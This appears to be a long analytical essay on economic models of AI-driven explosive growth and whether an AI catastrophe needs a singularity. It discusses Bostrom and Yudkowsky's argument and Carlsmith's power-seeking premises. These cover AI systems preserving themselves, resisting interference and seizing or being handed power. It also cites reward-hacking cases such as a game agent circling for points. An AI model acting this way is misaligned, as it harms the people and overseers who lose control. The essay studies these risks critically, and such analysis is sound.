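Jones and Tonetti also consider all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do with a computer. Workers receive about two-thirds of all income, and they suppose that half of this pays for cognitive work. Making this third of the economy's work unlimited would then raise output by 50%. For other values of $\sigma$ below 1, output is multiplied by $1/(1-s)$ raised to the power $\sigma/(1-\sigma)$. The table shows how many times larger total output becomes.

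| Share of income going to the unlimited tasks | $\sigma = 0.3$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

The software result is small in every column. For larger shares, the result depends almost entirely on $\sigma$. At $\sigma = 1$, no task is essential any more, and unlimited output of any one task makes total output infinite.

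The formula also assumes that nothing else changes, so the people who used to do the automated work stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were just as productive there, the exponent would rise to $1/(1-\sigma)$. With $\sigma = 0.3$, unlimited cognitive work would then raise output by nearly 80% instead of 19%. Assuming that everyone retrains this well is optimistic, but over several decades it seems more realistic than assuming they all stay idle.

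These figures assume that the economy gets all of today's software work for free and then doesn't change any further. They exclude any effect that better software might have on research.

### When machines do every task

In the task model of Aghion, Jones and Jones, every task is essential. Machines do a fraction of the tasks, which rises at a rate set outside the model, and people do the rest. If machines are plentiful and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is $\sigma = 0.5$, automating half of the remaining human tasks quadruples output. Output doubles because twice as many people work on each task that is left, and doubles again because half as many tasks limit it.

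If the human fraction shrinks by 5% a year, output grows by about 10% a year. Steady automation can therefore produce steady growth as long as some human tasks remain. Output at any date is still finite, because it can't exceed a fixed multiple of what people produce.

This limit disappears when machines do everything. Output is then proportional to the number of machines, as in Aghion and colleagues' Type I explosion, and growth accelerates as the machines get better. The elasticity of substitution no longer matters, because no slow human tasks are left to substitute for. If output also funds the research that improves the machines, output can become infinite in finite time, which is a Type II explosion.

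Jones and Tonetti also discuss what happens if people always have to do some of the work. They suggest that some tasks, such as running a kindergarten classroom or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, may need people for at least several decades. If 5% of tasks stay human forever, automating the rest raises output a great deal, but growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at that 5%. Nearly all of the economy's income ends up going to the human tasks, an extreme case of Baumol's cost disease.

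### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti wanted to measure how important automation has been so far and use the result to simulate the future. They took official data on output, labour and capital for American private business since 1950 and for several industries, such as farming, cars and computers. These data don't record which tasks machines had taken over, so they asked ChatGPT. In what they call their "heroic measurement", it listed about 100 to 150 essential tasks for an industry, then estimated how much of each task machines did in different years.

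By these estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti also assume that labour is more expensive than average in the tasks being automated at any moment. With $\sigma$ at 0.3, they find that machines' productivity at a given task grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's.

Firms gain nothing at the moment they automate a task, since they switch when the machine and the worker cost the same. The benefit comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving quickly. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would have been lost, even with all the later improvements in machines.

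The simulations also include research. Ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the higher output pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti run the model with two sets of numbers, one that continues the historical trends in private business and one in which machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry.

| | AI continues past patterns | Every industry improves like computers |
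|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Infinite income | Only if machines eventually do every task, and not this century | Before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

If AI follows past patterns, income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate. For about 75 years, nobody could tell from the growth figures whether the economy was heading for an explosion, a stable pace or a slowdown to 0.5% a year. Which of these happens depends on the last few tasks, which have almost no effect until machines can do nearly all the others.

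The model is very sensitive to one number, which Jones and Tonetti call $\Phi$. When total output rises by 1%, spending on research rises with it, and the resulting ideas and automation eventually raise output per person by $\Phi$%. If population grows at rate $n$ and output per person at rate $g$, total output grows at $g+n$. In the long run $g$ must therefore equal $\Phi(g+n)$, which gives

$$g = \frac{\Phi n}{1-\Phi}$$

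This holds in the middle case, where the fraction of tasks done by humans shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. For private business $\Phi$ is 0.95, so with population growth of 1% a year, income per person eventually grows by 19% a year. With a $\Phi$ of 0.90, it would grow by 9% a year. If population stopped growing, as United Nations projections suggest it will, growth in income per person would eventually be zero for any $\Phi$ below 1. "Continuation of historical patterns" can therefore describe very different distant futures.

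For computers, $\Phi$ is 2.06, high enough for an explosion even without population growth. The simple formula for the time to infinity, $1/(ag_0)$, gives about 23 years if $a$ is $\Phi - 1$ and initial growth is 4.2%. The full simulation takes nearly 40 years, and Jones and Tonetti attribute the delay to weak links.

The weakest part of the evidence is the count of automated tasks. If the true rate of automation were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the lower bound on machines' advantage in private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The historical data would then be consistent with machines improving barely faster than people, and the simulations would need quite different starting values. Jones and Tonetti describe the paper as preliminary and say its numbers may change.

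### Six years or forty

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) get a much faster result. In their simulation, a singularity occurs within six years when machines do all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors.

The model contains several research sectors that help each other. Better chips help software researchers, for example, and better software helps chip designers. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

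Loops that are too weak separately can be strong enough together. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software speeds up further progress in software by 0.6% and progress in chips by 0.5%, and that chips have the same effects in reverse. Neither technology could sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.6 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1%, progress in each speeds up by $0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1\%$, which is more than enough. (In the general version, the largest eigenvalue of the table of these effects has to exceed 1.)

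Jones and Tonetti's model can't represent a scenario in which machines take over software research while people still do most other work. It has a single stock of ideas, and research uses ordinary goods, so research and the rest of the economy automate at the same pace. Jones and Tonetti set the return to research at a third, an estimate from Bloom and colleagues' work on the whole economy. Davidson and colleagues calibrate their simulation to trends in AI progress, where returns seem to have been considerably higher.

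The two timelines also start at different points. The simulation by Davidson and colleagues starts with software research already fully automated. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, most of the 40 years pass while machines are still taking over human tasks. Someone who expects software research to be fully automated in 2045 could accept the six-year result and still expect the singularity at about the same time as Jones and Tonetti.

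The papers agree more about weak links than their dates suggest. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if tasks are automated fast enough. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, income becomes infinite only once automation has effectively removed the last weak links, which never happens if some tasks always need people. Reaching infinity in either paper therefore requires machines to keep taking over whatever is holding the economy back. The main dispute is how quickly they could do that outside software, where the work may involve factories, laboratories or patients.

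As with other growth equations, neither infinity can be literal, but the six-year result can support a claim about how fast the economy would grow before the model stopped describing it.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI is already speeding up its own development enough that progress would keep getting faster even if AI developers hired nobody and bought no more computers.

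Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Judging by past models, a 15% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about one point. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which makes the return to research about 1. Each 15% increase in research effort then eventually raises efficiency by another 15% and the score by another point. The loop can sustain itself if one more point makes research at least 15% more productive.

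The estimate of the actual effect starts from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 when any benefit was still doubtful, and Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. This is below the threshold of 15% per point, which would have required a gain of more than ninefold.

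The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the effect, and technical workers in another survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would be about 4% per point. Engineers' time is also only one input to AI research. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and other work that didn't directly train its released models, and faster programming doesn't speed up those computers.

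But the recent rate could be higher than the average over all 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, the rate would be more than 17% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold is also uncertain. The paper assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but it also lists an estimate of ten times a year by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. Using Ho's estimate in the formula, with the other inputs unchanged, roughly doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7%, so the estimated 9% would be enough. The paper's conclusion is therefore weak evidence, because it depends on which of two published estimates is used. In a note published by METR, the research group where they work, two of the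 paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

Most of the other evidence developers have released is about activity. Anthropic reported that the lines of code each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Both figures show that AI developers now depend heavily on AI, but a company can write eight times as much code without making discoveries any faster.

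In an April 2026 comparison of research decisions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. On AI research benchmarks, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they still fail at most complex debugging.

This unevenness could produce a burst of progress that soon ends. Suppose training an AI system requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing to zero, overall efficiency would only double. The weak-link formula therefore applies within AI research too. Some processes also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as efficient, even if an AI rewrites it.

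AI might also get much better at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, while improving slowly at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could make AI algorithms improve faster and faster without making the economy grow faster and faster, although a narrow system might discover methods that work more widely.

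### A lower ceiling or a longer wait

Harder ideas slow progress in these equations but don't create a ceiling. Growth can still become so slow that, over any period people could plan for, technology seems to have a low ceiling. Suppose that the return to research is a third and that research effort stays constant, with $\lambda = 1$. Technology then rises with the cube root of time, so each doubling takes eight times as long as the last. If one doubling takes 10 years, the next takes 80, and the tenth takes 1.3 billion.

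Diminishing returns to research would stall progress only if research effort stopped growing. If AI does the research, effort can keep growing as long as there is energy and material to build more machines, so diminishing returns would be a much weaker constraint. They might still delay progress by decades, or they might be hardly noticeable if returns to AI research are as high as they were for chips.

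A shortage of computing power can impose a real ceiling, but only until someone builds more computers. Recent research suggests that many algorithmic improvements work best at large scales. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability $C$ depends on the quality of the algorithms $A$ and on training compute $T$:

$$C = \min(A, T)\times T$$

With a fixed amount of computing $T$, capability stops rising at $T^2$, however good the algorithms become. Ten times as much computing raises that limit a hundredfold. Under this limit, a software-only explosion would stop early, and further growth would require more chip factories and power stations. Local opposition could delay that growth further. At least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled after local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

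Only a task that machines can never take over lowers the ceiling on economic output permanently. If 5% of the economy's work always needed people, and $\sigma$ was 0.5, automating everything else would multiply output by 20, or by 400 if everybody moved into the remaining jobs. After that, income would rise only as fast as people got better at those jobs, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. This ceiling is very low compared with the growth that physics seems to allow.

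A sufficiently advanced machine could presumably do anything a human body and brain can do, so it is hard to see why any task should need people forever. The most likely exceptions are jobs where customers insist on a person, such as professional sport. That preference would limit the value of what the economy produced for customers, but it wouldn't stop machines from becoming more intelligent, using more energy or building weapons.

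So for technology and intelligence, these bottlenecks look much more like delays than permanent limits, though the delay could be enormous. An economy growing 2.5% a year would take about 560 years to become a million times larger, whereas Jones and Tonetti's fastest simulation passes that point in less than 40.

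## Whether catastrophe requires an unbounded singularity

If bottlenecks delay machine intelligence without capping it, people may still end up sharing the world with machines far more capable than they are. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky built the best-known argument that such machines could cause an existential catastrophe, and it relies on a rapid intelligence explosion. If such an explosion is unlikely, the danger is smaller, but probably not by as much as one would expect.

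### The Bostrom–Yudkowsky argument

In Thorstad's account, the argument comes down to these premises:

1. Once machines can improve themselves, accelerating growth will quickly produce a superintelligence. (This depends on the height of the ceiling and on the speed of approach.)
2. A single system or project will then gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world. (This depends mainly on speed, but also on height.)
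3. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence may want something unrelated to human welfare. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis. (This depends on neither.)
4. Whatever its final goal, the system will probably find it useful to gather resources, preserve itself and resist interference. This is the instrumental convergence thesis. (This depends on neither.)

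Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that humanity may soon suffer an existential catastrophe unless people take serious precautions.

Premise 1 requires a ceiling on intelligence well above the human level and rapid progress towards it. Bostrom thought superintelligence would most likely emerge in a fast takeoff (minutes, hours or days) or a moderate one (months or years), and neither requires anything to become infinite.

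Premise 2 is where speed matters most. Suppose two projects follow the same exponential path, one of them a time $L$ behind the other. If capability doubles every $D$, the leader is ahead by a factor of

$$2^{L/D}$$

If capability doubles every two years, a leader six months ahead is 19% more capable than its rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times more capable, and if it doubles every week, 67 million times. A ceiling on capability limits this advantage. If nothing can be more than ten times as capable as a person, the leader can never be more than ten times ahead of a rival at the human level. The rival catches up after the leader reaches the ceiling, though the leader may already have used its advantage by then.

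Premises 3 and 4 concern what machines would want, so a limit on their capability would not refute either premise. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) discuss these premises as part of an argument about power-seeking, which they keep separate from the singularity hypothesis. They give the example of a system that wants only to prove theorems, which would still have a reason to want money because it could hire research assistants or pay for more computing.

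They also describe how a system can acquire the wrong goal by accident. Developers rewarded one program for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of winning the race. Another program learned to collect shields, which protected it from monsters, and kept collecting them where there were no monsters.

Critics have attacked both premises. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a truly general intelligence would reflect on its goals and might give up arbitrary or unethical ones. Bales and colleagues reply that some people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their goals this way. Ben Goertzel's objection seems better to me. He argues that what matters is the goals real systems will have, and that developers won't pick those at random from all possible goals. Peter Salib thinks that a machine unable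 to control the goals of an improved successor might refuse to build one. If he is right, the difficulty that makes premise 3 worrying also counts against premise 1, at least where machines rather than people decide whether to continue. Bales and colleagues regard all of this as unsettled.

### A finite threshold is enough

A river has to be only a couple of metres deep to drown a person, and a proof that no river is infinitely deep won't help anyone who can't swim. Catastrophe likewise requires capability above some level, and no more than that. Call the capability threshold $C^*$ and the ceiling $K$. Machines can reach the threshold only if

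$$K \ge C^*$$

A ceiling on AI capability protects people only if it lies below the level needed to cause a catastrophe. That level need not be infinite, so refuting a finite-time singularity or endless growth doesn't reduce the danger. The physical limits on computing also protect people only if they fall below that level.

The growth path affects when machines reach the threshold. The table shows how long this takes from the present level, for thresholds at ten and a thousand times that level.

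| How capability grows | Threshold at 10 times | Threshold at 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers's series for speed | 3.6 years | just under 4 years |
| Doubling every two years | 7 years | 20 years |
| In a straight line, adding a tenth of the present level every year | 90 years | 9,990 years |
| 2% a year | 116 years | 349 years |

Only the first of these paths ever becomes infinite, but all of them pass both thresholds. A ceiling at twenty times the present level, imposed with Verhulst's braking factor, completely prevents the threat in the right-hand column, where every entry becomes "never". It only briefly delays the threat in the left-hand column, where the times lengthen by 16% to 43%.

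This also explains why refuting growth by several orders of magnitude isn't enough. Someone could show that no machine will ever reach the targets Thorstad collected without showing that machines can't reach a threshold at ten times the human level, or at twice it.

The point came up in the comments on *Summary*, a forum post that condenses Thorstad's paper. One commenter asked why an intelligence explosion would have to be "sustained", when a few days might be enough. Someone defending the paper replied that short-lived acceleration would be like population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history like crossing the event horizon of a black hole. The first commenter answered that the break comes when people stop being the most intelligent agents in the world and lose control of their fate. Both can be right, because Thorstad is entitled to define a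 singularity as a very large change, and a smaller change may still be enough for a catastrophe.

Another commenter accepted that the case for minds orders of magnitude smarter than people was incomplete, but thought it would matter nearly as much if AI did orders of magnitude more intellectual labour than people. This claim is about the amount of thinking, so it could be true even if there is a low limit on how smart minds can be.

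But nobody has measured $C^*$, and it could be high. Greater intelligence doesn't always bring control. A common argument for a low $C^*$ is that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, but Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and have never controlled the fate of mice. The threshold also depends on what defenses people have, and different kinds of catastrophe will have different thresholds.

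Not everything that stops growth in AI would protect us from catastrophe. War or natural disaster could end progress in AI before it became dangerous, but Bales and colleagues call this cold comfort, because a disaster severe enough to end that progress permanently would probably be a global catastrophe itself.

The threshold argument shows what kind of ceiling would be reassuring. It gives no reason to believe that machines would do harm once they could. That reason still has to come from premises 3 and 4 or from something that replaces them.

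### What Thorstad concludes

Thorstad calls denying the singularity hypothesis "a promising strategy for combatting the Bostrom-Yudkowsky argument", and thinks critics have underrated it. If growth is slower than the hypothesis claims, one system is less likely to outpace all the others. If growth stops earlier, the system will lack what Bostrom calls "cognitive superpowers", and advocates of the argument will have to show both that machines could cause an existential catastrophe and that they would want to.

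He doesn't conclude that AI poses no existential risk. He commends the people who have tried to argue for the risk without a singularity, but he sets them three hurdles:

- Slower growth gives rivals more time to compete for power and gives everybody more time to learn and react, so it is harder to see how machines would come to dominate the world.
- Less powerful machines may be unable to cause a catastrophe of this size. Thorstad notes a growing agreement that even somebody who used every existing nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of one.
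- More distant threats are less urgent. Safety research on today's systems may not apply to later ones, and future generations should know more and have more money to spend on the problem.

A simple sum shows how much depends on these hurdles. Let $p$ be the probability of a singularity, $x$ the probability of catastrophe if one happens, and $y$ the probability if none does. The total risk is

$$px + (1-p)y$$

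Suppose, using invented numbers, that $x$ is 20% and Thorstad persuades someone to lower $p$ from 50% to 5%. If $y$ is 5%, their estimate of the risk falls from 12.5% to just under 6%. If $y$ is 0.1%, it falls from 10% to about 1%. Doubts about the singularity therefore lower the estimate much more for people who already think that AI would be fairly safe without one.

### Arguments that need no explosion

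Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote the most detailed of these arguments. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that also make plans and understand how power works. His premises are that by 2070:

1. People will be able to build such systems at an affordable cost.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
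3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but look attractive to use.
4. Some of these systems will seek power, doing more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage or something comparable.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

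Carlsmith put the probability that all six premises would come true at about 5% in April 2021, and had raised it to more than 10% by May 2022. He calls the estimate subjective and highly unstable. A system slightly better than the best human strategist would meet his definition, so none of the premises requires an improvement of several orders of magnitude. He says he focuses less than others on self-improvement and very rapid progress, and doesn't regard a sudden, concentrated takeoff as essential.

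Bales and colleagues list three ways AI systems could gain power. The systems might be far more capable than people, they might be far more numerous, or people might hand them power because the systems are useful, as when an army lets software control its drones. Only the first requires a high ceiling on intelligence. A thousand copies of a human-level system, doubling in number every year, would pass a billion in 20 years without any copy being more intelligent than the first.

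*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) also doesn't assume that AI seeks power. It suggests that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending and workers receive about 60% of national income. Governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need soldiers who are willing to obey.

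If machines did this work better and more cheaply, people would lose that influence. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as with some oil-rich governments now, and a police force of machines would have no officers who might refuse an order to break up a protest. Kulveit and colleagues think that even if no machine plotted against anyone, people could end up unable to influence anything important, and possibly unable to feed themselves.

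Gradual disempowerment could happen once AI can do most jobs roughly as well as people and at a lower cost. If that is right, even a limit on AI ability exactly at the human level wouldn't protect people.

### Several powers instead of one

Thorstad's first hurdle assumes that a world with several competing powers is safer than a world with one. The opposite may be true for gradual disempowerment, because competition could push people to give up control. A company that insists on human managers may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defence may fall behind its rivals. This could happen without any system ever becoming dominant.

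Carlsmith also allows for many systems, since his fifth premise concerns the combined effect of their power-seeking. Bales and colleagues say that a large population of AI systems could seize power if its members cooperated, but systems with different goals might have as much reason to oppose each other as to oppose people. A human government could also side with some of them against the rest. These possibilities make the case for a takeover by many systems weaker than it looks, and anyone who expects one needs to explain why the systems would end up on the same side.

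Slower change also gives people time to object. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, with every feedback making the danger worse. He expects people to form movements, change their minds and fight over AI well before it can replace them. They might do so because of what they believe is coming, just as customers who wrongly think a bank is about to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. He calls a social upheaval caused by the expectation of a technological singularity a "social singularity".

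Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that resistance in one part of society can weaken people's position in another. If AI takes most jobs and voters persuade the government to share out the profits, people will have an income. But they will depend on the state for it, while the state will no longer depend on their taxes, which weakens their political position.

The comparison with oil states gives this limited support. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Governments have also banned child labour and restricted polluting industries despite the cost to business. Kulveit and colleagues could fairly answer that in all these cases the government still needed its citizens, so the past can't show what would happen once it no longer did.

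Neither side has conclusive evidence. Jedlička shows that a smooth slide into disempowerment is only one of many possible futures, but not that the others are safe, and he expects major conflict in some of them.

### Weaker machines

Thorstad's second hurdle is harder to clear. He says Carlsmith replaces superpowers with more ordinary abilities, such as hacking, making money, influencing people and getting access to weapons. Carlsmith thinks these might be enough because the machines would be working against anyone who tried to stop them. Fallout from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or outwit the people containing it.

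That explains why an AI disaster might be harder to contain than an ordinary accident, but it doesn't establish that the disaster would be existential. Carlsmith's fourth premise involves damage on the scale of a trillion dollars, which is less than 1% of what the world produces in a year. The fifth involves nearly everyone losing power forever. Most of the increase in harm needed for an existential catastrophe occurs between these two premises, and Thorstad objects that Carlsmith says too little about how machines would cause it.

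Kulveit and colleagues can avoid this objection because in their scenario people hand over power, so machines never have to take it by force. But they must still show that the result would be bad enough to count as a catastrophe. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs.

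A falling share of income could leave people worse off even as their total income rises, because the supply of land doesn't grow with the economy. If the economy grew a thousandfold while people's share of income fell to 1%, their total income would be ten times what the whole economy produces now. But if all earners spent the same fraction of their income on land, people could afford only 1% of it, far too little to feed eight billion people by present methods. With ten times today's income, they might well find other ways to produce food. Whether they went hungry would depend on how scarce land and energy became and on whether the law still protected their property.

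Relative disempowerment might count as an existential catastrophe by itself. Kulveit and colleagues say it would be an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fell, because people could no longer direct resources towards the ends they chose. This is reasonable under a definition based on potential, provided the loss is permanent. It is less clear whether disempowerment qualifies under a definition based on expected value, because that depends on what the machines do with the future instead. Readers who think of catastrophe as mass death may feel that the word is being used in a different sense.

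### Later dates

The third hurdle matters more for what people should do now than for whether catastrophe is possible. Carlsmith says his main arguments don't depend on any particular date. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers should expect to live to see whether he was right. If progress is slower, the same argument could apply to 2170 with every premise still true.

Thorstad is right that this would change the practical conclusion. Work on the safety of current systems might be useless by then, just as safety techniques for the logic-based expert systems of earlier decades might be of little use for neural networks. His advice to leave the problem to richer and better-informed successors makes sense as long as they can still solve it.

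Gradual disempowerment casts doubt on that condition. If people lose influence little by little, they may lose the ability to reverse the process long before they suffer any obvious harm. Kulveit and colleagues add that the process could begin before machines can do the work. Students who expect AI to take over a profession have less reason to train for it, and employers have less reason to train them. Human skills then decline early, and the profession needs machines sooner.

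The weak point is that nobody knows where the point of no return would be. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that might help find it, such as AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. By their figures, workers' share of American income had stayed near 60% for more than a century when they wrote in 2025, so that measure showed no sign of the process. They also say no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it, which limits the value of an early warning.

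### Slow benefits and fast harms

All three hurdles rest on the idea that slow progress is reassuring. The economist Charles Jones, who co-wrote the weak-link simulations, argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that dangers could arrive quickly even if AI transforms the economy slowly. In his view, weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because improving one link in a chain does little good if another is weaker, whereas breaking one link can make the whole chain useless.

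Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes the accident behind one version of this idea. In 1986 unusually cold weather made the rubber seals on the space shuttle Challenger brittle, and the shuttle exploded, which better engines wouldn't have prevented.

The weak-link formula can show the size of the asymmetry. Suppose an attack cuts a task to a fraction $f$ of its former level. If the task's share of income is $s$ and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, output changes by the factor

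$$\frac{Y'}{Y} = \frac{1}{1-s+s/f}$$

Software's share is about 2%. The table gives the change in total output for the three elasticities used for the benefits of automation.

| What happens to software | $\sigma = 0.3$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes unlimited | +1% | +2% | +6% |
| It falls by 90% | −51% | −15% | −7% |
| It falls by 99% | −95% | −66% | −19% |

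At the middle elasticity, more software could raise output by at most 2%, while losing nearly all software would reduce output by two-thirds. The gap is smaller when other inputs can replace software more easily. The loss estimates rely on a formula that economists use for gradual changes, not sudden breakdowns. Losses in a real attack could be smaller, because some firms would restore their systems within days, or larger, because others might depend on software more than its price reflects.

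An AI that was excellent at programming but mediocre at everything else could add little to economic growth and still be dangerous, so slow growth would not be evidence that the risk is low. Jones mentions that someone might use such a system to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

The asymmetry alone doesn't make the harm existential. World output doubled in the 19 years up to 2019, so losing half of it would return the world roughly to the early 2000s. That would be a terrible disaster, but people could recover. An existential catastrophe would have to break a link that people can't live without or can't rebuild. In slides for a talk in May 2026, Jones gave as an example a virus more lethal than Ebola that causes no symptoms for three months. He also observed that nuclear weapons have been manageable because so few people have them.

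Jones's brief remarks don't take into account that weak links hinder attackers too. Somebody who wants to start a pandemic has to design the virus, obtain materials, do the laboratory work, check the result and release it. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding at each step, and so a 1 in 100,000 chance of completing all five. If AI makes two steps certain and doesn't help with the other three, the chance rises to 1 in 1,000, so those three steps still stop nearly every attacker.

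But with a thousand independent attackers, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 1% to 63%. A weak link that protects people against one attacker may not protect them against many, which is the point of Jones's remark about nuclear weapons.

### How close current systems are

Laboratory work is one step that might hold an attacker back. In a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in 2026, novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Those with access to AI models from mid-2025 were not significantly more likely to complete the full set of core tasks than those with only the internet. The trial doesn't show how much newer models would help, or how much any model would help a trained biologist.

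In September 2026 Anthropic judged that its model could help people make known kinds of mass-casualty weapons, but not novel ones. This finding is more worrying, although it is a company's judgement of its own product and not an experimental result.

Both findings are a long way from existential harm. A novice who finishes a set of laboratory tasks doesn't yet have a weapon, and a known weapon that killed a million people would kill about one person in every 8,300. To cause an existential catastrophe, a weapon would have to kill nearly everyone or leave survivors who could never rebuild. The known weapons that Anthropic had in mind have never come close to either, which is why the distinction between known and novel weapons matters. We also can't infer from the two findings how far away the capability threshold is for other kinds of catastrophe. Gradual disempowerment would require no weapons,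 only machines that do ordinary work more cheaply than people.

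## How a ceiling changes what is lost and what delay costs

A catastrophe that killed everybody would kill about 8.3 billion people, wherever the limits on technology lie. It would also prevent all later lives, and the number of those lives depends on the limits. *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead, 2013) quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed most people see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger, because if 1% of people survived, civilisation could continue on Earth for another billion years.

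### Ten trillion lives a second

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He took it to contain $10^{13}$ stars. A civilisation with very advanced technology might use each star to power $10^{42}$ computer operations a second, and he put the processing power of a human brain at about $10^{17}$ operations a second. The supercluster could therefore support

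$$\frac{10^{13}\times10^{42}}{10^{17}} = 10^{38}$$

simulated human minds at once. If each of them lives for a century, every century's delay in settling the supercluster costs $10^{38}$ lives, or about $10^{29}$ a second. For readers who doubt that a computer could house a person, Bostrom also gave an estimate with 10 billion biological humans around each star. On that estimate, every second of delay costs more than ten trillion lives.

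These numbers depend on a high ceiling, since people would have to be able to settle other stars, but they don't depend on growth without limit. They are far below what physics allows, because the reachable universe contains at least a hundred million times as many stars as Bostrom counted.

He meant "astronomical waste" to refer to the loss from delay. Other writers often use the phrase for the loss from extinction. *Astronomical waste*, a wiki entry on the subject, suggests calling the loss from extinction "astronomical stakes" instead.

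The estimate looks like an argument for developing technology as quickly as possible, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Suppose that a settled supercluster would support $K$ lives a year for $D$ years. A delay of $d$ years costs $Kd$ lives. Lowering the probability of an existential catastrophe by $p$ saves $pKD$ lives on average. The safer, slower course is better if

$$pKD > Kd, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{d}{D}$$

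The height of the ceiling, $K$, cancels out when delay is compared with extinction, because a higher ceiling makes both worse by the same factor. The choice between speed and safety therefore depends on $D$, how long the good period would last. Galaxies last for billions of years. If $D$ is one billion years, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years, and Bostrom's figure was "over 10 million". He advised utilitarians to forget about speed and minimise existential risk.

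### What a year's delay costs

Bostrom's comparison assumes that value stays level for a very long time. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* uses a more general method that also covers value that keeps growing. It plots the value of humanity's existence at each moment, so the area under the curve is the total value of the future. The value per year is $v_0$ now and $v_\tau$ at the end date $\tau$.

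Suppose first that something outside human control sets the end date, such as the death of the last stars. A delay of $d$ years gives humanity $d$ more years at about the present level but takes away $d$ years at the final level. It therefore costs

$$(v_\tau - v_0)\,d$$

The shape of the curve in between affects how large this amount is compared with the whole future, but not the amount itself.

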